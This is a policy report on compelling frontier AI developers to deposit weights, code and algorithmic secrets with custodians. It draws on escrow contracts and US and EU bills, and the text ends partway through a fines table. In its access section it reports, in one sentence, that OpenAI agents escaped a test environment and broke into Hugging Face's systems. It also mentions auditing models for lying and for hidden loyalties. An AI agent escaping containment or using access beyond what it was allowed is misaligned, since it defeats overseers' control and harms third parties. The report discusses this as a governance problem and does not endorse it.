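# Forced Disclosure of Frontier AI Algorithms: Third-Party Custody and Conditional Release

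## What developers keep secret and how a conditional deposit would work

A conditional deposit rule for AI would require a company to give a trusted third party material it normally keeps secret, or access to it, and the third party would pass the material on if a stated condition were met. The rule would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No government appears to have such a rule in force. Parts of one exist separately in escrow contracts that protect buyers of business software, bills that would give governments access to AI models before release, software licences that become open after a delay, and proposals from AI researchers who want rival companies, or everyone, to see how the most powerful systems work. Whether these parts could be combined into a workable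 rule depends first on what a model consists of.

### The parts of a frontier model

A large AI model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. Training code runs enormous amounts of data through the network and adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the network's predictions. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them, with the software and chips to run them, has the model. Serving code runs the model across many chips and returns answers to users, usually with written instructions and filters around the model. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the size of the network or how sharply each batch may change the numbers. The rest is know-how, such as which experiments failed, which data turned out to matter, and how to keep a training run going through weeks of hardware faults.

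Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to sorting models into "open" and "closed" because they see AI as a stack of separate components, from computing power to labour, controlled by different parties. The same objection applies to a deposit statute that names only "the model", which could let a developer hand over the weights and keep everything that explains how it made them. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, borrow a more useful division from the researcher Irene Solaiman: the model itself, the material for analysing its risks (such as the developer's own test results), and the material for replicating it. Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to build a model, mostly belong in the third category.

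These parts differ in how they can leave a building.

| Part | Copying | Reading | Remembering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Exact and cheap, but the file runs to terabytes | People can run and probe the numbers, not read them | Impossible |
| Training and serving code | Exact and easy | Engineers can read it | The main ideas, not the text |
| Training data | Possible but bulky | In samples | Sources and selection methods only |
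| Hyperparameters | Trivial | Easy, given the code | Often, since the list is short |
| Know-how | Only as far as someone has written it down | In internal documents, in part | It sits in memory already |

Developers keep most of this secret, though some publish their weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how open developers are, reported an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) were among the most opaque areas. The fall may partly reflect the new indicators and companies added in the 2025 edition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that developers are leaving more algorithmic secrets unpublished for commercial reasons, and that protecting these secrets from theft is likely more neglected than protecting weights.

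Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a developer using a two-year-old training recipe would need about 36 times as much compute as one using the current recipe. These secrets are therefore valuable but go out of date quickly, which matters for any rule that releases them after a delay.

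Algorithmic progress is also hard to contain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes in its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* that it is "often memorizable". Guards can watch for someone carrying out a file of several terabytes, but they can't search an inspector's memory. To keep algorithmic progress inside a datacentre, a project would have to stop its researchers from leaving or communicating with the outside. Even then, the group guesses that about 14% would leak, though it calls the figure very rough and says its members are not security experts.

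### Deposit, custodian, beneficiary, triggers, enforcement

An imaginary statute illustrates the parts that any scheme of this kind has. The statute covers every developer that uses more than 10^26 operations of training compute on a model (the coverage trigger). Within a month of crossing that threshold, the developer must lodge the model's weights and serving code (the deposit) with a national laboratory (the custodian). If the developer goes bankrupt (the release trigger), the laboratory passes the deposit to a public agency (the beneficiary) so that hospitals and firms that depend on the model can keep using it. The scheme also needs enforcement, which means somebody must have the power to fine the developer, or to stop it selling the model, when the deposit is late, incomplete or false.

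A trusted third party can address three problems that Bluemke and colleagues identify with sharing information directly. The recipient can pass on whatever it receives (the copy problem). The fact the recipient needs often comes bundled with facts it doesn't, as when a barman checking a customer's age on a driving licence also learns their height and eye colour. And the sender can alter the information before sending it, without the recipient knowing (the edit problem). But the third party then knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so someone has to oversee it.

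Edits are a particular problem for deposits because the depositor has a motive to cheat. *Proof of Retention*, a 2026 essay on preserving retired models, describes a cryptographic method by which a developer could repeatedly prove that it still holds a file matching a registered fingerprint. The essay acknowledges that a developer could register a file of zeros and keep that instead. Someone with access to the real system therefore has to carry out a correspondence check, a test of whether the deposited material is what the developer actually trains or runs.

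A custodian does not need to hold a readable copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips would encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body would decide whether to grant the key.

### From answering questions to publication

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits access into three choices: which part of a model outsiders can access, what they may do with it, and which outsiders qualify. Combining these choices gives a rough scale of access.

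At the lowest level of disclosure, the developer answers questions by filling in reports or letting outsiders send prompts to the model and read the replies. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) call this black-box access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. Their grey-box level adds features such as the probabilities behind each word and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers the weights, the network's internal activity, the training data and the developer's design documents. Outsiders can get any of these levels of access remotely or through on-site inspection, where they examine the material on the developer's machines and leave without a copy. The next level above inspection is giving the custodian a copy, and the highest is publication.

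Kembery and colleagues warn that the word "spectrum" suggests that usefulness rises with access, which it may not. The terms of a visit can matter more than its place on the spectrum. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Although the inspection was on site, in some respects it gave the investigators less access than a paying customer gets.

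The largest step for the developer is from allowing inspection to letting a custodian hold a copy. Once the custodian has a copy, the developer can no longer withdraw access and must rely on the custodian's honesty and security.

### Four reasons to compel developers

The least demanding reason is to check what developers claim about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency can't do this alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Goyal and colleagues tested how much access an auditor needs by training neural networks to act as auditors and varying their access, number of queries and size. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that swaps the model's real answer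 for another. When the auditors tried to detect lies by four language models, most of the improvement came from the first step of access to the internals. The first two experiments used small purpose-built classifiers, so they are only suggestive for frontier systems, but swapping answers is close to the cheating that a correspondence check has to catch. Safety checking therefore requires access to the running model and some of its internals, but no third party has to hold a copy and nothing has to be released.

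Slowing a race between developers requires a different kind of deposit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes *Racing to Ruin*, a study by MIT and Columbia researchers that models two firms competing under the threat of disaster. In the model, a stable slowdown depends on some transparency about each other's development and on each firm being able to see the other as trustworthy and rational. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the firms in the race.) The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* goes further, arguing that publishing all algorithms removes the reason to hurry because they are a company's main advantage over competitors. *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race*, a 2026 essay, proposes only that developers be required to let researchers at rival companies use any model they deploy internally, without sharing weights or code. These last two proposals depend on the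 material reaching rivals promptly. A deposit that stayed sealed would not slow a race, and a two-year delay would remove most of the effect if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right.

Others worry that one company or government will control the best systems. The AI 2040 plan proposes two remedies, each requiring different material in the deposit. Published algorithms help other companies catch up. A public record of each training run would expose hidden loyalties, which are tendencies that a developer secretly trains into a model to serve its own ends. For this, the deposit must contain training logs and data, since nobody can detect a loyalty by inspecting the weights. However, release doesn't automatically spread power. Nobel and colleagues point out that technology giants can also use openness to entrench themselves, and weights are of little use to anyone who lacks the chips to run them.

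The remaining reason is continuity, the traditional purpose of software escrow. If a developer goes out of business, its customers lose the model. Continuity is the only one of the four reasons that clearly needs both a held copy and a release trigger. The deposit consists of the weights, the serving code and the configuration, and the recipe can stay secret. Cost is no obstacle, since *Proof of Retention* estimates storage at a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy. The same essay notes that Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep its released models' weights for as long as the company exists. That promise does not cover the company's own failure.

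### The case against

Each custodian adds another place from which a developer's secrets could be stolen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the research institute RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems, but a deposit increases that number. There were no confirmed public cases of stolen weights as of December 2025, but a court has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. The nearest precedent for a careless release to trusted outsiders is Meta's LLaMA. As Hurel and colleagues recount, Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023 without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full weights turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

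Proliferation is a separate worry because it arises even when the custodian releases the deposit as the rule requires. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, cut off users and repair safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can do none of this for a copy once someone has downloaded the weights. The same paper acknowledges that open weights have benefits, including private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers, and would restrict only frontier models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that publicly releasing weights capable of helping to build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because release is irreversible and also gives terrorists access. This objection applies most strongly to publishing the deposit and hardly at all to inspecting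 it.

Forced disclosure could also reduce investment, because a company that must share its discoveries has less reason to pay for them and some reason to wait for a competitor's. The essay on internal model transparency describes this free-riding and counts it as the benefit, since less spending on automated AI research means a slower race. Someone who wants faster medical or scientific progress from AI would see the same effect as a drawback. The disagreement is about whether the race is too fast, and changing the terms of the deposit won't settle it. The essay also concedes that its rule would probably speed up overall progress in the short term by letting lagging firms back into the race.

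### What existing laws and bills compel

Legislators have so far concentrated on access and reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that current frontier AI frameworks centre on safety plans, published summaries, risk assessment and mitigation. Nearly all also require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorised access, so a deposit rule would be in tension with developers' existing duties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access" but does not define the term.

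American proposals vary in strictness. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would require developers to give the government their code, training data, weights and architectural details on request, and would bar them from deploying a covered model unless they complied. The Secure AI Act of 2026 would require advance access for the National Security Agency, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* by the law firm King & Spalding. In July, Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* on a House bill that would add third-party audits and emergency orders to suspend a model. The milder executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according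 to the consultancy ML Strategies.

None of these measures appears to have a custodian release the material to someone else when a condition is met. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no enacted or proposed AI law that combines compulsory deposit with conditional release. The closest thing to a forced-release rule is an academic proposal, *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), which would require developers to publish small models distilled from their large ones, but not the large models themselves.

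Anyone drafting the missing rule would have to borrow from arrangements built for other purposes. Developers could evade it by depositing an outdated recipe, serving rivals a weakened model, charging prohibitive prices for access, or leaving important know-how unwritten. The same questions therefore apply to each precedent and proposal. What does the developer deposit, and who holds it? What triggers its release, and who receives it? Who can enforce the duty? How could a developer comply with the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose?

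## Software escrow contracts

Software customers have used conditional deposits for decades to protect themselves against a supplier's failure. Developers usually license a program as object code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. They keep the source code, which programmers write and edit, so a customer whose developer disappears can't repair the program. In a source code escrow, the developer deposits the source code with a third company, the escrow agent, which gives it to the customer if the developer fails in a way the contract describes. The records-management company Iron Mountain, which used to run a large escrow business, claims to have created the industry in 1982.

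*Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (Raymond, 2007) explains that developers are usually reluctant to deposit source code and often agree because they would otherwise lose the sale, especially when a small developer deals with a large customer. The customer wants insurance, and sometimes also a threat for arguments over support.

### From deposit to release

The *SourceFlex Software Source Code Escrow Agreement* (2000), a contract between the Californian escrow agent SourceFile and a London company, The Global Name Registry, follows the usual sequence. The developer delivers a sealed parcel containing the source code and instructions for compiling it into a runnable program. The developer promises that a reasonably skilled programmer could maintain the software from the parcel without help. The developer must deposit each new version within 30 days of releasing it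 to the customer.

A customer who believes that a release event has occurred notifies SourceFile in writing, and SourceFile forwards the notice to the developer. The developer has 30 days to send "contrary instructions", a written statement that the event has not occurred or that the developer has fixed the problem. If the developer doesn't respond, SourceFile sends the customer a copy of the deposited material. If the developer objects, SourceFile keeps the material until both sides agree, a court rules or an arbitrator decides. An Iron Mountain clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Contrary Instructions Clause in Contracts* gives the developer only ten business days to object.

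The developer can object to a release without evidence, so a single letter can lead to a lawsuit. Raymond describes a rarer alternative called demand release, in which the agent hands over the code as soon as the customer asks and the developer must seek a remedy afterwards. Neither arrangement suits frontier AI well. If Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress is right, a training recipe would lose most of its value during a year of litigation. But releasing model weights immediately on a mistaken claim could be impossible to undo.

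After release, SourceFile's customer may use the code only to maintain and support the software. It must keep the code confidential and destroy it when its licence ends, and the developer still owns the intellectual property. *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, likewise describes rights that typically last as long as the original licence. Virginia's state technology agency, VITA, offers a broader model clause in its *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), which gives the state a perpetual licence and lets it share the code with a support contractor. Even these broader terms keep the code among a few people, so ordinary escrow offers little guidance on releasing material to rivals or the public. The agreement covering the Qt software toolkit, however, does provide for public release.

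Only a customer with a valid licence and no unpaid fees can enforce the SourceFile agreement. The developer can decline to renew it after the first three years by giving 45 days' notice. If bills go unpaid, SourceFile can end the agreement and return the deposited material to the developer. A mandate would have to prevent the agreement from ending in either of these ways.

### Release events and bankruptcy

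The usual release events are bankruptcy, business closure, abandoned maintenance and serious breach of contract. Under VITA's clause, maintenance counts as abandoned after 60 days. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide by a British escrow firm, adds a new owner's failure to maintain equivalent protection and a failure to keep the deposit up to date. For AI systems, Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* suggests further events, such as a price rise above an agreed threshold or the withdrawal of a model version the customer depends on. All of these are failures towards a customer, so a trigger based on how capable or dangerous a model has become would have to come from another source.

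Bankruptcy is the most obvious release event but also the hardest to enforce. In the United States, a bankruptcy trustee may reject contracts under which both sides still have duties to perform. In the 1985 case *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers*, a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology licence. The licensee lost the right to use the technology and could only claim damages from the bankrupt company.

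Congress responded with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. When a trustee rejects a licence of intellectual property, the licensee can now treat the licence as finished or keep its rights as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy. A licensee that keeps its rights must still pay royalties in full and can't force the bankrupt company to continue supporting the software. However, the trustee may not stop the licensee from obtaining the material from "another entity", such as an escrow agent, if the contract allows this. The protection also covers any agreement "supplementary" to the licence, so SourceFile's lawyers described the escrow contract as supplementary.

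Raymond warns that a clause releasing the code "on bankruptcy" might fail when the customer needs it, because section 365(e) of the Bankruptcy Code overrides contract terms that change the parties' rights solely because one of them has become insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. In 2007 Raymond found no case law that settled whether section 365(n) would protect such a clause. It is safer to make the release depend on the supplier's failure to maintain the software or on the trustee's rejection of the licence. The trustee can also keep the licence in force and transfer it to another company, and the customer may then have to accept that company's support instead of receiving the code.

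These rules are a problem for a statute that makes bankruptcy the release trigger. Section 365(n) protects licensees who bargained for their rights before the developer failed. A hospital that pays to send questions to a model on the developer's servers may have no licence to the weights, and a public agency or a rival named in the statute would have none either. The legislature would have to say how the custodian could release the deposit while creditors were trying to sell the same weights, which might be the company's most valuable asset.

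### How an agent checks the deposit

Escrow agents promise to store what they receive, but most promise little about its contents. SourceFile runs some routine tests, such as whether the files are source code and unencrypted, but otherwise accepts no duty to find out whether the deposit contains the right material. Under Iron Mountain's standard form, included in a 2018 file from the Louisiana Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget's review of a state police software contract, the agent visually compares the deposit with the developer's description. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* gives an example: if the description lists three CDs labelled A, B and C, staff count the CDs and read the labels. The form does not require the agent to remind the developer about a missing deposit, or to tell the customer about one, unless someone has ordered a tracking service.

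Customers who want more can order tests. VITA's guidance and Iron Mountain's price levels follow nearly the same order.

| Test | What the tester does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File list | Checks that the files open and carry no viruses | They may be the wrong files |
| Inventory | Looks for build instructions and lists the tools needed | The instructions may not work |
| Compile | Rebuilds the program from the deposit on a clean machine | It may be an old or different version |
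| Binary comparison | Compares the rebuilt program with the one the customer runs | It may not work in a new environment |
| Full usability | Installs and runs the rebuilt program | Nobody may know how to change it |

In an Escode *Independent Build Verification*, a consultant creates a new environment, rebuilds the software and records every fix needed along the way. Escode charges from £1,500 to more than £15,000 for verification, depending on the depth. The binary comparison is the nearest commercial equivalent to a correspondence check, because it tests the deposit against the product in use. (Government inspectors of Huawei's code have faced the same problem under the name of build equivalence.)

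The published figures on incomplete deposits come from Iron Mountain, which sold verification and had an interest in making unverified deposits look bad. Its 2009 press release, *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification*, reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed further input from programmers. The company's later FAQ raised the first figure to over 76%, left the second at 92%, and added that 38% of verified deposits lacked configuration or build instructions. Its other marketing cited unnamed studies for a range of 80–90%.

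None of these figures comes with a sample size or a definition of "incomplete". They also cover only the deposits that customers sent for analysis. Iron Mountain's *Enterprise Escrow Best Practices Report* says that customers verify just over half of "qualified" agreements, and the unverified deposits could be better or worse. The percentages deserve little trust, but it's plausible that many deposits are unusable without the developer's help, since few developers have to rebuild their own software from a deposit.

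### What a large language model would need

To keep a large language model available after its developer failed, an escrow agent would need the weights, the code that defines the network, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), the serving code and the right version of every supporting program. Besides these files, the agent would need chips to run the model. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten chips with 200 gigabytes each. Answering questions takes additional memory, and a public service would need many more chips.

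Retraining the model is far harder. Suppose the original run took 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a modern training chip. One chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days. A cluster of 30,000 chips would need more than three months, even if nothing went wrong.

| Item | To run the model | To retrain it | Can a deposit of files supply it? |
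|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Needed | Not needed if starting afresh | Yes |
| Network code and tokenizer | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Serving code and settings | Needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Training code and hyperparameters | Not needed | Needed | Yes |
| Training data | Not needed | Needed | The files, but not always the right to use them |
| Chips and power | Tens of chips at the very least | Tens of thousands of chips | No |
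| Staff knowledge | Some | A great deal | Only what somebody has written down |

Data rights are a problem even when the developer is willing to deposit its training data. Codekeeper accepts training data only if the depositor has the right to deposit it, and warns that data licensed from others may carry restrictions. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* makes the depositor responsible for obtaining every third-party consent that the agent and the customer will need. A frontier developer that has licensed text from many publishers and collected conversations from millions of users might never get all those consents.

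A long-standing problem with escrow is that the customer gets the code without the staff who understand it. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* lists this among the most common problems, since the code may be poorly documented and the customer may not know how to use it. Some contracts therefore lift any ban on hiring the developer's staff once a release event occurs. This helps after a bankruptcy, when the staff need new jobs, but it would help much less if the law forced a healthy company to release its training recipe while the people who understood it still worked there.

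Escrow firms now advertise services for AI models. Codekeeper offers *AI escrow* from $599 a month and will hold models. Escode's guide lists weights, hyperparameters, chip requirements and descriptions of the training data. EscrowTech's *Technology Escrow Services* includes training sets, parameters and model architecture. These are sales pages, so they show what the firms offer but not how well the services work.

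The firms mostly aim their offers at companies that build products on other companies' models. Codekeeper tells customers that they can't deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider, only what they have built around it, such as prompts, settings and any fine-tuned versions they own. It also sells a more expensive service that keeps rented chips running for an agreed period, because customers can't recover a live AI system from files alone. Escode suggests depositing the access keys when a product depends on someone else's model, but a key is useless once the model's provider has shut down its servers. None of the three firms advertises that a frontier developer has deposited its main models.

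Escrow agents can check deposited weights much more reliably than algorithmic secrets. An agent can test weights by loading them and comparing the answers with those of the live model, which is roughly equivalent to a binary comparison. For a training recipe, the equivalent of compiling source code is a full training run, and no agent will use 2.9 million chip-days for a test. Codekeeper's most thorough check confirms that the models load, the prompts execute and the workflows run, none of which requires retraining. An agent could use the recipe to train a small model, but might miss an omission that matters only at large scale.

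### Depositors with a reason to hold back

In commercial escrow, the customer polices the deposit. It negotiates the list of materials, orders the tests and can refuse to buy the software if the developer won't cooperate. Iron Mountain's form makes the customer solely responsible for checking whether the agent has accepted an update. The developers in Iron Mountain's figures had little to gain from an incomplete deposit, so carelessness is probably enough to explain most of the gaps. Under a mandate, the developer would benefit from leaving material out, and the beneficiary might be an agency that never expects to run the model or a rival that can't tell what is missing.

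A frontier developer could exploit several ordinary escrow terms without breaking them. SourceFile's deadline for updates starts when the developer releases a new version to the customer, so a developer that used its best model only inside the company would never have to deposit it. Escode lists failure to update the deposit as a reason to release it, but the beneficiary would then receive the outdated version, which the developer minds losing least. A fine or a ban on sales would be a better penalty. Because releases are rare, nobody may discover a useless deposit for years. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, cited this rarity as one reason escrow might be unnecessary.

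Mezrich also criticised the limited liability of escrow agents. SourceFile accepts no responsibility for lost profits, and both the developer and the customer must cover its legal costs unless it commits fraud or serious misconduct. These terms may be reasonable when the agent charges $1,200 a year to store business software. An agent that held frontier weights on the same terms would bear almost none of the loss if someone stole them.

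VITA's model clause is a better starting point for a mandate. The agent must test each deposit within 30 days and report to the state agency in writing. If it finds faults, the supplier helps correct them and the agent retests until the deposit passes. The supplier pays for the escrow. But as a customer, Virginia has the working program on its own machines, so the agent can compare the deposit with it. A custodian under an AI statute would need the same access to the developer's live system, including models that the public can't use.

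Compulsory deposit can work when the material is simple. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, requires the companies that run domain registries to deposit their registration data with an approved agent, as Escode's *Built for Regulatory Alignment* notes. For registrars, which sell domain names to the public, ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Deposit Verification* (2022) has the agent check every record against a technical specification. A computer can do this because the required fields are known in advance. Regulators could write a similar specification for weights and serving code, with a test that the deposited model gives the same answers as the live one. They couldn't write one for a training recipe, which differs between companies and changes constantly, so the custodian would need engineers who could question the developer's staff about what was missing.

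## Bills and laws that compel access to AI models

A commercial customer can withhold payment until its supplier deposits something usable, while a government can keep the product off the market or fine the developer for each day of delay. Two American bills and one European law apply these government powers to AI models. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or Secure AI Act, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Department of Energy demand almost everything a developer has. Congress has passed neither bill. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2026.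 All three have a coverage trigger and a body that receives or inspects the material, but none appears to have a release trigger.

### What governments could demand

Under the Secure AI Act, a developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The access would include the weights, configuration files, runtimes (the software that executes the model) and libraries needed to operate it. A continuity deposit would contain roughly the same material. The NSA could run the model and look for dangerous abilities, but it would not get the training code, data or recipe.

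The bill requires the developer to "make available" access, which could mean sending a copy or letting officials work on the developer's machines. King & Spalding advises developers to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets", so its lawyers seem to expect developers to send copies. The bill's access provisions do not limit how long the NSA may keep the material or require the agency to delete it.

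The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a much longer list. The Secretary of Energy could request the underlying code, the training data, the weights, the "interface engine or other implementation", and detailed information about the training and architecture. The Secretary could ask only for what is necessary for a new evaluation programme, but the programme is so broad that this limit would exclude little. The programme would test models for loss of control, deception and usefulness as weapons, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and prepare options for controlling superintelligent AI, including nationalisation.

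Of the three, only this bill clearly covers algorithmic secrets in full. Its demand for detailed information could even require engineers to write down unrecorded know-how, although officials would have to know what to ask for. The bill provides for classified testing but has no clause protecting trade secrets, so developers would have to rely on general federal law. Some would probably argue in court that the government had taken their property.

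Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can first request the documents that the Act already requires a developer to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The documents must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the computing power used, and where the training data came from. A developer that writes nothing down is therefore breaking the law, which partly addresses the problem of unwritten know-how, although the required descriptions are not complete instructions for building the model.

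If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The AI Office can also do this to investigate Europe-wide risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may request access through an API (an interface that lets programs query the model) or by other technical means, "including source code". Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that the other technical means include them, but a developer could dispute this.

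| | Secure AI Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | NSA | Department of Energy | European Commission |
| Weights | Yes | On request | Not named |
| Code | Whatever is needed to run the model | All of it, on request | Source code, during an evaluation |
| Training data | No | On request | Documents describing it |
| Training methods | No | On request | Documents describing them |
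| Timing | 21 days before release | Whenever the Secretary asks | Within a period the Commission sets |

### Disputes over coverage

The Secure AI Act covers any model, or combination of models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would devise tests to decide which capabilities count. Some members would be experts working for AI developers, but they could not vote on matters that would directly benefit their employers.

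This definition fits the bill's purpose better than a compute threshold, because the NSA wants to know what a model can do. However, finding out whether the duty applies requires testing the model, and before release only the developer can do so. A developer that tests lightly could sincerely conclude that its model is not covered.

NIST would also keep a public registry of frontier models, and developers could contest the requirement to register. The bill includes no procedure for contesting NSA access, and it does not specify whether a developer may release a model while a registry dispute is pending.

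The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, though Biometric Update notes that some high-risk systems might fall below that threshold. The Secretary of Energy could change the definition only with Congress's approval, so a dispute over whether a model is covered would be about how to count operations. For example, the bill does not specify whether to include the computing power used to fine-tune a model after its main training run. A developer that disagreed with the department would have to go to court. If it deployed the model in the meantime and lost, it would owe at least $1 million for every day of deployment.

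Developers have less to gain from disputing coverage in Europe. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra safety duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. But the powers in Articles 91 and 92 extend to developers of other general-purpose models, so a developer that won the argument would still have to hand over documents and could face an evaluation of its compliance. A model's age helps its developer more, because models put on the European market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

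### Models that never leave the company

Under the escrow contracts described earlier, a developer could avoid depositing its best model by using it only inside the company. The Secure AI Act has the same gap because its deadline is 21 days before a model is introduced into commerce. A developer could use an unreleased model for a year to write the company's code and design the next model without telling the NSA.

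The EU rules mostly apply to models placed on the market. A recital to the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an internal model to help build its commercial ones might not qualify for this exclusion, but the Commission would have to make that case.

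The Hawley-Blumenthal bill probably covers internal models. Its definition of a covered developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the duty to hand over material is separate from the ban on deployment. However, the definition also requires that the system be "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer might argue that a purely internal system is not.

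The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that relies on outside auditors, avoids this argument by explicitly covering internal use. The July 2026 version requires the largest developers' auditors to assess the risks of models used inside the company, and requires developers to send the Department of Commerce a summary of those risks about every three months. Of the texts discussed here, it is the clearest model for a deposit rule meant to cover a company's most advanced system.

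### Late, incomplete or altered deliveries

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2028. The Secure AI Act would require it to give the NSA access by 9 February, but it does so on 23 February and releases the model on schedule. The director of NIST would then have to detect the breach and notify the Attorney General. The Attorney General would have to warn the developer and give it seven days to comply. To comply, the developer would have to withdraw the model from the market and show that the NSA has access.

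A developer that did both within the week would apparently owe nothing, no matter how long it had sold the model before the warning, so it could wait for the warning before complying. The remedy also assumes that a developer can withdraw its model. A developer that had published the weights could take down the download page, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

A developer that refuses to withdraw its model would be fined for each day the model is available without "voluntary security guidance", the advice that the NSA would issue after testing. The bill gives the NSA no deadline for issuing this guidance, so a developer that gave access three days late could keep paying for months while the agency finished its work. But a developer that gives access on time can release the model on day 21 even if the tests are unfinished. King & Spalding point out that the bill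 also has no process for resolving disagreements about the results, and that nothing obliges a developer to fix what the NSA finds.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is harsher on delay because it has no warning or grace period and bars developers that have not complied from deploying at all. But it sets no deadline for answering a request. The department would have to set one in each request or by regulation, and developers would argue about whether it was reasonable.

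The Commission must set a deadline in its requests. It can fine a developer that misses the deadline, refuses access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer with good lawyers could therefore draw the procedure out for a long time, even though the duty is clear.

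None of the three requires a check that the model submitted is the model released. Under the Secure AI Act, a developer could give the NSA one version of a model and then train it further during the 21 days before release. The bill does not define how much a model must change to count as a new one. For its registry, the developer itself attests that it submitted the model for testing. After release, the NSA could send the same questions to its own copy and to the public service, but different answers might come from a different filter or set of written instructions as easily as from different weights.

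The Department of Energy would be better able to check whether the deployed implementation, the weights and the training records are consistent, since it could request all three. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to defining the problem. It counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the compute threshold, and it requires a new public report whenever a developer makes a "substantial modification" to a model.

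### How large the fines are

The fines are small relative to frontier developers' revenue. The Secure AI Act's minimum of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million over a year, and the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day comes to $365 million. Article 101 of the EU AI Act instead caps fines at 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The FRONTIER Act classes a developer as "very large" only if, over three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The revenue threshold, about $1.67 billion a year, gives a low benchmark for revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is at the high end, with reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024.

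| Fine | Amount over a year | Share of $1.67 billion | Share of $350 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
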